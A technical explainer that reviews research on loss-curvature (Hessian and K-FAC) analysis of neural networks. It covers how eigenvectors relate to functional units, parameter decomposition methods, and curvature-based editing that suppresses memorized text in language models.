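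In the four-unit example, an outlier direction would match a learned feature. For an input at μ, the gradient of the logit has length 2 in the detector's weights and 2 in its output weight. Ignoring noise, the most strongly curved direction for that cluster therefore changes the detector's weights and its output weight by equal amounts. This direction would be a two-step unit in parameter decomposition's sense. However, the four clusters have equal eigenvalues, so a computed eigenvector could mix several of these units.

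The same check is feasible in a trained network, such as the XOR network that Ben Arous and colleagues simulated, which has 1,000 input dimensions, 20 hidden units and only 20,020 weights. One could compute the leading eigenvectors of its full Hessian and see whether each combines the detectors for one cluster with their output weights. Making the clusters unequally common would help to separate their eigenvalues, so that tied eigenvalues could no longer explain an eigenvector that mixes clusters.

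## Why an eigenvector need not be a functional unit

The XOR network's outliers matched its learned features, but its task was simple enough for an exact proof. In *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, CallumMcDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022) sketched a more general argument that Hessian eigenvectors follow features in any network that fits its data well. They concluded that how flat or steep the loss is around a minimum depends on how many independent features the network has and how large they are.

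### The Hessian at a perfect fit

The argument uses the split of the Hessian into the Gauss–Newton matrix G and a remainder. Suppose a network has a single output f, and let ℓ be the loss on one example. The remainder is multiplied by the slope of ℓ in f, which is zero at a perfect fit because every example's loss is at its minimum. Only G is left:

∂²L/∂θₐ∂θ_b = average of ℓ″ · (∂f/∂θₐ)(∂f/∂θ_b),

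where ℓ″ is the second derivative of ℓ with respect to f. With the squared error ½(f − y)², ℓ″ is 1, and each entry of the Hessian is the average product of two output derivatives.

The post uses the example f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos x and treats the derivatives of f with respect to its parameters, which are 1, x and cos x, as the network's features. If the inputs are spread evenly from −π to π, the product of any two different features averages to zero. The Hessian is then diagonal, with entries 1, 3.29 and 0.5. Each eigenvector changes the weight of one feature, and its eigenvalue is that feature's mean square. If a second weight also multiplied x, raising one of the two and lowering the other by the same amount would leave f unchanged, so the Hessian would gain an eigenvalue of zero.

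The result depends on the inputs. If they are spread from 0 to π instead, the features are no longer independent, and the top eigenvector becomes (0.44, 0.89, −0.15), a mixture of all three features, although the network still computes the same function. This is consistent with the post, which claims only that eigenvectors correspond to combinations of features that are orthogonal over the data, not that each feature has its own eigenvector.

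A commenter, carboniferous_umbraculum, objected that most networks have many outputs, so the curvature of the loss is a matrix rather than a single number that factors out of the sum. Bushnaq asked whether any practical loss has terms that link different outputs, and the commenter later agreed that the point mattered less than it had seemed. But softmax with cross-entropy does have these terms, such as the −0.14 that linked the cat and dog logits in the earlier example. A softmax classifier also cannot reach a perfect fit with finite weights, and its Gauss–Newton curvature shrinks toward zero as it gets closer to one. The derivation therefore suits squared error better than the classifiers in which researchers usually measure outliers.

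The same commenter asked what "feature" means here. The example is linear in its parameters, so its derivatives look like natural features, but a deep network's derivatives depend on all the weights. Calling them features might amount to defining a feature as an output derivative. Bushnaq replied that a feature is a function from the input to the activation of some neurons, or to a linear combination of activations. For very small changes in the weights, a deep network behaves like one large linear layer, and the derivatives show what each feature looks like in that layer. Bushnaq called the argument "just a suggestive hint".

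Another commenter, tailcalled, proposed measuring how strongly an input contains an eigenvector's feature by how much the output changes as the weights move along the eigenvector. When the network fits the data perfectly under squared error, the eigenvalue is the average square of this change. The outputs are therefore most sensitive, on average, to movement along the top eigenvector, and this averaging causes several of the problems below.

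### Mixing two units

Suppose a network has two functional units and uses each on half of its inputs. On inputs that use the first unit, the output's gradient is u = (1, 0), and on the others it is v = (0.6, 0.8). At a perfect fit,

H = ½(uuᵀ + vvᵀ),

which has 0.68 and 0.32 on the diagonal and 0.24 in the other two entries. Its eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2. The eigenvectors point along u + v and u − v, so neither matches a unit. A step along either eigenvector changes the outputs of both units by equal amounts, in the same direction for u + v and in opposite directions for u − v.

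A step along u would not be selective either, because it changes the second unit's output by 0.6 times as much as the first's. To change only the first unit, the step must be along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v. So when units overlap, the direction that describes a unit differs from the direction that changes only that unit.

No further analysis of H could recover u and v, because two units with perpendicular gradients (1.13, 0.57) and (0.28, −0.57) would give the same Hessian, up to rounding. The two networks have different individual gradients, but averaging them discards that information.

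The eigenvectors mix the units less when one unit dominates. If the network uses the first unit on 90% of inputs, the top eigenvector is only about 3 degrees from u. The other eigenvector must be perpendicular to the top one, so it is about 40 degrees from v. A dominant feature can therefore match the top eigenvector well, as the shifted images of Kwag and colleagues did, even if the remaining eigenvectors match no feature.

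### Rare units, rescaled weights and crowded directions

The Hessian is an average over inputs, so rarely used units tend to fall into the bulk. A unit used on one input in a thousand would need an output gradient about 32 times as long as that of a constantly used unit to give the same eigenvalue. Real networks may have a much wider range of frequencies. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in 2026, two parts of an attention layer that direct attention to recent tokens were needed at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, and they counted a part as in use if its average importance was above one in a million. An average Hessian emphasises weights that many inputs share, which is useful for K-FAC-based editing but not for finding units that few inputs use.

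Rescaling the weights, which changed the sharpness of a linear network without changing its function, can also make one unit look more important than another. Take a network with two ReLU units that reproduces its input x:

f(x) = b₁ · ReLU(a₁x) − b₂ · ReLU(−a₂x).

The first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. Suppose positive and negative inputs are equally common and each have a mean square of 1. When all four weights equal 1, the Hessian has two eigenvalues of 1, one per unit. Multiplying a₁ by 10 and dividing b₁ by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises the first unit's eigenvalue to about 50, so it now looks like an outlier.

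The rescaling also changes the eigenvector. The outgoing weight b₁ accounts for half of its squared length before the rescaling and 99.99% afterwards. So even the layer where an outlier seems to lie can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Dividing by Adam's running averages had a similar effect on the language model's spectrum. A penalty on squared weights would reduce the freedom to choose the scale, because it favours a₁ = b₁ = 1.

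A network can also have more functional units than there are perpendicular directions to represent them. Suppose three units have gradients of length 1 in the same plane, 120 degrees apart, and the network uses them equally often. Their average Hessian has two eigenvalues of ½, so every direction in the plane is an eigenvector. Two perpendicular eigenvectors cannot represent three units, and the equal eigenvalues do not favour any particular pair. Braun and colleagues make a related point about the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into perpendicular parts. It finds at most as many parts as the matrix's rank, so at most two in a matrix that maps five features into two dimensions.

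The Hessian of a network with millions of weights has millions of eigenvectors, but few of them are outliers. In the 2026 decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, the language model needed an average of 205 of about 10,000 parts at each position. If units are this numerous, the few outliers of an ordinary image classifier could at best represent groups of them.

### Factoring each example's curvature

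Several methods avoid the average by analysing each example separately. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, stay closest to the Hessian. For each example, they compute a Fisher matrix F, which is that example's contribution to the Gauss–Newton matrix. For a small weight change δ, ½δᵀFδ approximates how much the model's predictions on the example change. They then look for a shared list of directions h₁, h₂, … such that each example's matrix is approximately

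w₁h₁h₁ᵀ + w₂h₂h₂ᵀ + …,

with weights w that differ between examples but are never negative.

In the two-unit example, each input's matrix is either uuᵀ or vvᵀ, both of which have rank 1. Adding positive multiples of two different matrices of this kind always gives a matrix of rank 2, so an exact two-part factorization must use u and v themselves, up to sign and length. The directions need not be perpendicular, and researchers can choose how many to look for.

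Matena and Raffel also rescale every example's matrix to the same overall size so that atypical examples with very large matrices don't dominate. This also gives more weight to confident predictions, whose curvature is small. Rare units still have little influence on the fit because they appear in few examples.

They applied the method to a language model with 360 million parameters on four tasks. To keep the matrices manageable, they used a random projection to compress each list of parameter derivatives to at most about 16,000 numbers. People looked at the examples with the largest weights for each component and found a common theme in 78% of components for topic classification and 90% for trivia questions, compared with 3% and 1% for random groups of examples. One component responded to questions about losing weight quickly, and another to questions about the year in which someone died.

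Their comparisons include the closest thing to a direct test of the mixing problem. Two of the methods start from the same gradients, those of the model's top prediction on each example. One factors them with non-negative weights, and the other takes their singular vectors, which are the eigenvectors of the averaged matrix of gradient products. Matena and Raffel moved the model's weights along randomly chosen components and measured how much more the predictions changed on a component's top examples than on random examples:

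| Task | Non-negative factors | Singular vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (2 classes) | 16.9 | 5.6 |
| Topic (10 classes) | 25.5 | 4.5 |
| Intent (151 classes) | 15.5 | 2.3 |
| Trivia questions | 51.1 | 4.0 |

The non-negative factors were 3 to 13 times as selective as the singular vectors. Before each step, Matena and Raffel removed the component's overlap with the others, except those too similar to it, much as (0.8, −0.6) removes the overlap of u with v. Singular vectors are already perpendicular, so this does not help them. The result does not cover the Hessian's outliers, because Matena and Raffel used the gradients of one predicted answer and chose components at random instead of from the top of the spectrum. But it shows that perpendicular directions can be much less selective than overlapping ones found in the same data.

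These gradients can also have the same bias toward labels as outliers. On the topic task, 95% of the non-negative components computed from gradients had the same predicted topic for all of their top 16 examples, compared with 36% for the full Fisher matrices, which include every possible answer. A method that uses only the predicted answer may therefore sort examples mainly by that answer, even if it does not average the examples.

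### L3D and sparse gradients

Local loss landscape decomposition, or L3D, replaces curvature with gradients. Chrisman and colleagues measure how far a model's output on one example is from its output on another, using squared error or a similar measure for probabilities. They then differentiate this distance with respect to the weights. They need a second example because the distance between an output and itself is zero, and so is its gradient. The algorithm learns two matrices, V_in and V_out, by repeating these steps:

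1. Pair every example in a batch with a random other example and compute the gradient of the distance between their outputs.
2. Multiply each gradient by V_in to get one score per candidate direction.
3. Keep the largest 10% of the scores in the batch and set the rest to zero.
4. Multiply the remaining scores by V_out to rebuild the gradients.
5. Adjust both matrices to reduce the error, and rescale the directions in V_out to length 1.

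The limit on the number of scores favours units over eigenvectors. In the example with two units, V_out could contain u and v, and V_in could have rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). The gradient u would then get scores 1 and 0, and v would get 0 and 1. With eigenvectors, each gradient would need two nonzero scores. To save memory, Chrisman and colleagues also restrict each direction to low-rank changes of the weight matrices.

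Their first test was the toy network with five features and two hidden dimensions, which has to reconstruct its inputs. Each feature is active on only 5% of inputs. L3D recovered five directions, one per feature, and their input weights were almost parallel to the network's own. The rebuilt gradients still had an error of 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference when several features are active at once. They measure this error by length, and it would be only about 4% if measured by squared length.

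This network is an easier test of overlapping units than it seems, because each feature has its own input and output weights. The features overlap in the hidden layer, but the five units are perpendicular in parameter space. Chrisman and colleagues therefore built a second network whose computations share weights, with ten inputs contributing to ten outputs through five hidden units. L3D again found one direction per input, with an error of 6.4%, and the contributions calculated from these directions correlated strongly with the true ones (r² = 0.92). In a deeper network that squared five inputs, L3D also separated the inputs, but with an error of 32%. Chrisman and colleagues had kept the 10% limit, which allowed fewer than one direction per example on average.

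Chrisman and colleagues then applied L3D to one attention block of an 8-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories, looking for 100 directions. The error was 40%. Many directions had recognizable themes, such as continuing "Once upon" with "a" or "Thank" with "you". In one block of a small image classifier, the error was 23%, but the directions were harder to interpret and 40% of them were never used. Chrisman and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they tested selective changes only in toy models.

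The themes from the stories are also weak evidence of mechanisms. Two texts in which the next token is "you" would have similar output gradients even if the model recognized them in different ways, just as images of the same class do in a classifier. Chrisman and colleagues chose a middle layer to avoid directions that only match the next token, but the gradients are still computed backward from the output. A better test would be to move the weights along one direction and check whether this affects one way of predicting "you" or all of them.

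### Decomposing the weights instead of their sensitivity

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* points out that L3D reconstructs gradients rather than weights, so its directions need not add up to the network's weights. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, introduced by Braun and colleagues, splits all of the network's weights into components that must add up to the original weights. It uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on an example, then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output. A further penalty favours components that involve few layers and have low rank.

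On the network with five features and two hidden dimensions, the components matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.998 but were about 11% too short. The method also separated 100 functions computed by 50 neurons. However, each component is as large as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on settings such as the number of components allowed per example.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dealt with both problems. They split each weight matrix into parts of rank 1, which take much less memory. They trained small networks to predict which parts an example needs, instead of fixing the number of active parts. They then shrank the other parts by random amounts to check that the output stayed the same. On the network with five features, the average cosine was 1.000 and the lengths were within 1%.

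The new and old methods also gave different results for the network that computes 100 functions. The old method split the output matrix into about 100 parts, one per function. The new method found 50 parts that the network always uses together, so they form a single unit. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result came from a poor choice of how many components to allow. A decomposition can therefore look convincing and still be wrong, even in a toy network.

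The 2026 version, by Bushnaq and colleagues, searches for the most damaging ways to remove the parts that should not matter, instead of relying only on random removals. It also penalizes parts that matter for many inputs, which discourages merging unrelated computations. The number of parts in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000 when they varied the number available eightfold. In Matena and Raffel's method, by contrast, general components split into more specific ones as the number of components grew.

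The result is still an approximation. When the language model ran with only the parts marked as needed, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level it had reached after about 12% of its original training. The parts marked as unneeded can also matter when they are removed together. A 20-step search for a damaging combination of removals found one that changed the model's predictions moderately, but a 320-step search found one that changed them almost 50 times as much.

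### What remains of the Hessian idea

All these methods keep the idea that a network's outputs are sensitive to the weights it is using. Matena and Raffel also keep the curvature, but don't average it over examples. L3D keeps only first derivatives, although averaging the products of its gradients would give a matrix much like G. The later parameter decompositions test whether weights are used by removing parts of them, rather than by measuring local sensitivity. This matters for confident classifiers, whose important weights can have little curvature.

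Removal also partly solves the coordinate problem. Rescaling a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights rescales the parts of those weights too, so removing a part has the same effect on the output as before. Curvature and L3D's gradients, however, change under this rescaling. Removal still depends somewhat on coordinates. Braun and colleagues note that their preference for low rank can penalize a computation for being spread over several layers.

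These methods lack some advantages of eigenvectors, which need no training and are unique unless eigenvalues are tied. The two approaches may also describe different weights. The largest eigenvalues that Meterez and colleagues found in a language model belonged mostly to its unembedding layer, which Bushnaq and colleagues left out of their decomposition. To compare the approaches, one could compute the Hessian of Bushnaq and colleagues' model for only the 24 matrices they decomposed and express its top eigenvectors in terms of the parts they found. If the mixing and frequency arguments are right, each eigenvector should combine many parts, most of which the model uses on nearly every input.

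## What high-curvature and low-curvature weights do

Single eigenvectors may mix functional units, but large groups of directions could still differ in what they do. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They sorted the components of a trained network's weights by curvature, deleted the flattest ones and measured which abilities the network lost.

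### K-FAC for one weight matrix

The exact curvature matrix is too large to compute even for one layer of a large language model. A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs has 44 million entries, so its block of the Gauss–Newton matrix has about 1.9 quadrillion. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC to speed up training. K-FAC replaces each block with two much smaller matrices, which for this layer would have 16 million and 121 million entries.

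For a weight matrix W with input features h and backpropagated errors δ, K-FAC averages hhᵀ over the data to get an input matrix and δδᵀ to get an output matrix. It computes the errors using labels sampled from the network's own predictions, so it needs no labelled data.

Let v be a pattern of inputs and u a pattern of outputs, both of length 1. A step along uvᵀ makes the layer produce more of u when it receives v. The exact curvature along this step is the average of (u·δ)²(v·h)², but K-FAC multiplies the average of (u·δ)² by the average of (v·h)². If each square is 2 on half of the examples and 0 on the other half, K-FAC gives a curvature of 1. The exact value is 2 if the squares are nonzero on the same examples and 0 if they are nonzero on different ones. K-FAC can therefore misestimate the curvature of weights that link a specific input pattern to a specific output pattern, as a functional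 unit might.

K-FAC also omits the remainder R and all interactions between layers, and in Papyan's tests it misplaced the outliers of image classifiers. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) note in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* that the original K-FAC covers only fully connected layers without weight sharing. A transformer applies the same matrix at every token position, so using K-FAC on one requires a further assumption.

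Merullo and colleagues edit a weight matrix in four steps:

1. Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of the input matrix, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of the output matrix, with eigenvalues λᵢ.
2. Rewrite W as the sum of all components Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. This changes the coordinates but not the weights.
3. Rank the components by λᵢμⱼ, which is their curvature according to K-FAC.
4. Keep components from the top of the list until they hold a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the other coefficients to zero.

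If both small matrices have eigenvalues 5 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 25, 5, 5 and 1. Keeping at least 60% of the total curvature requires only the first component, while keeping at least 90% requires the first three. With those three, the edited matrix usually still has rank 2.

The ranking ignores the size of the coefficients. In K-FAC's quadratic approximation, deleting a component raises the loss by ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ². Deleting a component with a curvature of 1 and a coefficient of 2 raises the loss by 2, while deleting one with a curvature of 5 and a coefficient of 0.1 raises it by only 0.025, yet the ranking puts the first one up for deletion sooner. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a public project to reproduce the work on a smaller model, proposes ranking by λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ² instead. It lists only the original paper's figures as expected results, so it is not yet a replication.

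### Sharp on one passage, flat on average

Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* explains why memorization falls at the low-curvature end of the spectrum when the loss is averaged over many examples, even though earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorized example curves sharply.

Averaging over the training data dilutes the curvature of directions that few passages use. Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 of its million training passages, and the loss on each has a curvature of 500 along a direction that affects no other passage. The average curvature along each of these directions is only 0.0005, while a shared mechanism with a curvature of 1 on every passage has an average of 1. If all 1,000 memorized passages depended on the same direction, its average curvature would be 0.5. Memorization therefore looks flat partly because memorized passages are rare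 and partly because their sharp directions differ.

Each example adds zero or a positive amount to the Gauss–Newton curvature, so averaging dilutes the private directions but doesn't cancel them, although Merullo and colleagues write that they largely cancel. Confidence may further reduce the curvature from memorized passages, because a model that can recite a text probably predicts most of its tokens with near certainty. The evidence that single memorized examples are sharp is also partly indirect, since two of the studies Merullo and colleagues cite measured curvature with respect to the inputs, not the weights.

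*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) works out the same reversal for sensitivity to inputs. A function can memorize data points by fitting each with its own narrow bump. In ten input dimensions, halving a bump's width doubles its slope but divides the volume it covers by 1,024, so the average squared slope falls by a factor of 256. Very low average sensitivity alone therefore cannot distinguish memorization from useful learning.

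### Deleting the flattest components

The main experiment used OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. Merullo and colleagues collected passages from its training data that it could continue word for word. They then edited two weight matrices in the MLP of each of three late layers, keeping 60% of the curvature. Exact recitation of the training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On other text, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) rose from 19.04 to 22.84. The loss therefore rose by about 0.18, so the edit also did some general damage.

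The damage was uneven:

| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of such problems, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. On a test of multi-step arithmetic, it fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, a relative loss above the range given in the table. Accuracy on Boolean expressions, which require logic but no arithmetic, rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

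General damage cannot easily explain the loss of arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues also edited the model with Balanced Subnet (BSN), an unlearning method that switches off individual weights to raise the loss on a chosen set of memorized texts. That edit raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.59, but left GSM8K accuracy at 61.0%. But BSN changed different weights, so the comparison does not show that low curvature was the reason. The layers changed by the first edit might be important for arithmetic regardless of curvature. Deleting enough random components from the same matrices to cause the same general damage would distinguish between the two explanations.

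Factual recall hints that breadth of use matters. The edited model lost few facts from common relations, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on the rarest relations, such as a company's chief executive, fell by as much as 78%. The order of the relations came from an earlier model and only roughly reflects frequency, but the pattern is what the averaging argument predicts.

Low curvature therefore does not mean that a component stores memorized text. Arithmetic could depend on memorized sums or on a precise general procedure that few texts need, and Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Recomputing the curvature on arithmetic problems would test whether the components that arithmetic needs have low curvature because few texts use them. If so, they should rank higher, and an edit based on the new ranking should keep them.

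This also matters for methods that treat flat directions as safe to change. *CrispEdit* (2026) confines edits to low-curvature components, using the same K-FAC products, to preserve general abilities. *CurvDelta* (2026) does the same for learning and unlearning. Under the K-FAC approximation, it ensures that a layer's contribution to the damage is at most half the largest allowed curvature times the squared size of the weight change. Such a bound covers only behaviour represented in the data used to estimate the curvature. If those data contain little arithmetic, weights needed for arithmetic can appear safe to change.

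Merullo and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, an image classifier with the same basic architecture as a language model. They trained it with random wrong labels on 10% of the images, which it could fit only by memorizing them. After the edit, the model gave 3.5% of these images their wrong training label, down from 81.6%, and gave 66.5% the correct label, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, so in this model the deleted components had lowered that accuracy overall.

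### A baseline without curvature

Sorting by curvature might be unnecessary. Singular value decomposition (SVD) needs only the weight matrix, with no data or loss, and the simplest edit is to delete the directions with the smallest singular values. Merullo and colleagues compared the methods on the training passages and on famous historical quotations, which they had not used to choose any settings:

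| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BSN | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

On this model, SVD did about as well as K-FAC. The two methods edited different sets of weights, because each used its own best settings and SVD worked best in a single layer. The result still shows that curvature is not needed to suppress recitation at this level of perplexity.

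Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter version of the model, where 27.7% of quotations remained after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit, at similar perplexities. The advantage was also clearer in the vision transformer, where both edits left 3.5% of the wrong labels, but SVD recovered fewer correct labels (58.9%) and raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8%. The benchmark tables for the language model cover K-FAC and BSN but not SVD, so they do not show whether an SVD edit would also preserve performance on logic and reduce it on arithmetic.

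Although SVD worked well in this one comparison on MLP layers, a direction's singular value is an unreliable guide to its importance. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) found that deleting the 20% of directions with the smallest singular values from the unembedding layer raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 more than deleting random ones.

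Exact recitation is also easy to break. A 50-token continuation counts only if every token is right, so an edit that gave each token an independent 7% chance of being wrong would leave under 3% of continuations intact. One early mistake can also cause later ones, because the model continues from its own output. Merullo and colleagues therefore counted near matches too, and the edited model's output still matched at least three quarters of the original for only 8.8% of the training passages. But changing the position of the prompts raised the average length of exactly recited text from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, so some memorized text was still recoverable after the edit.

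*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) shows why methods should be compared at equal damage to general language ability. It removes attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between token positions. Removing random heads from GPT-2-XL, an older model, sometimes left fewer memorized sequences than removing carefully chosen ones (330 versus 473), but it also raised perplexity from 10.08 to 146.82. Removing the chosen heads reduced recitation while keeping most of the model's language ability, again without sorting weights by curvature.

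### Repeating the test with exact curvature

In the closest follow-up, *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) avoided K-FAC's approximation. They used a ResNet-20, which is small enough to compute each layer's Gauss–Newton matrix exactly. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10 and trained the network until it classified every training image correctly. Then they projected one layer's weights onto the top k eigenvectors of that layer's matrix and measured what the network could still do.

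In the first layer, about 45 eigenvectors were enough for the network to reach nearly full accuracy on ordinary images, but it classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as k increased, so no cutoff separated them. These results don't rely on K-FAC, and they support the link between flat directions and memorization, but only in some layers.

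The averaging argument only partly explains the results for the noise images. When Bernstein and colleagues deleted the nine sharpest directions of a single noise image, accuracy on all the noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on ordinary training images stayed at 100%. The memorized images must therefore have shared some of the weights they depended on, rather than each having its own direction as in the simple example.

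Mislabelled photographs were harder to separate by curvature than noise images. Bernstein and colleagues trained another network with wrong labels on 10% of the images and measured how much each image contributed to the curvature of each eigenvector in the first layer. The noise images had contributed mostly at the low-curvature end of the spectrum, but the mislabelled photographs contributed the same proportion of the curvature throughout. This makes sense because a cat labelled as a truck still activates the same features as other cats.

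Projecting the weights nevertheless removed some of the wrong labels, and the data used to approximate the curvature mattered. When Bernstein and colleagues approximated the curvature of the whole network from correctly labelled images only, the top directions favoured the true task over the wrong labels. When they included the mislabelled images, this separation broke down, although individual layers still showed some. The curvature was supposed to make it unnecessary to know which labels are correct.

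They also solved a linear model that shows why deleting flat directions can remove useful knowledge. Its inputs contain useful features and d noise features of variance 1. Let m be the number of training examples minus the number of useful features. A useful feature stands out from the noise only if its variance is above 1 + √(d/m), which is 1.5 for d = 100 and m = 400. Below that, its eigenvector mixes with the noise eigenvectors, so deleting the flat directions also deletes part of the feature. Deleting some directions improves the model's predictions when many labels are wrong but worsens them when few are. This may be why the edit improved the vision transformer, which had fitted many wrong labels, but raised the language model's perplexity.

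### From bands to mechanisms

These experiments compare parts of the spectrum that contain far more directions than any set of outliers. Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly different texts activated the top 10% and the bottom 50% of the K-FAC directions in the weights. Memorized passages activated the bottom half about 1.6 times as strongly as open-book questions did. In a matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs, the top 10% would contain 4.4 million directions, compared with about 8,192 outliers in the whole language model that Meterez and colleagues measured. Nearly all of the top band would therefore lie in the power-law tail, so a difference between the two bands is not evidence about outliers specifically.

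Merullo and colleagues also do not tie any single component to a single mechanism. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* tested whether curvature can sort known parts into mechanisms. Parameter decomposition had already split 20 toy networks into rank-1 parts, and the correct grouping was known. Mayner grouped the parts by several similarity measures and scored each grouping on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Grouping together parts that the network needs on the same inputs scored 0.99. Grouping by K-FAC similarity scored 0.25, and grouping only by the parts' effects on the output scored about zero.

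K-FAC similarity was higher for two parts of the same mechanism than for two parts of different mechanisms 94% of the time, but this was not enough to recover the groups in most of the networks. In 27 artificial decompositions where joint use was uninformative, K-FAC scored higher, at 0.31, so it may be useful when joint use, the better signal, is missing.

Mayner then compared the methods on a language model with 67 million parameters. One prompt was "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", with "her" as the next word. Mayner switched off all the parts, then switched on only the groups selected for this behaviour. The groups based on joint use restored 99.9% of the lost log-probability of "her", while the K-FAC groups restored 0.1%.
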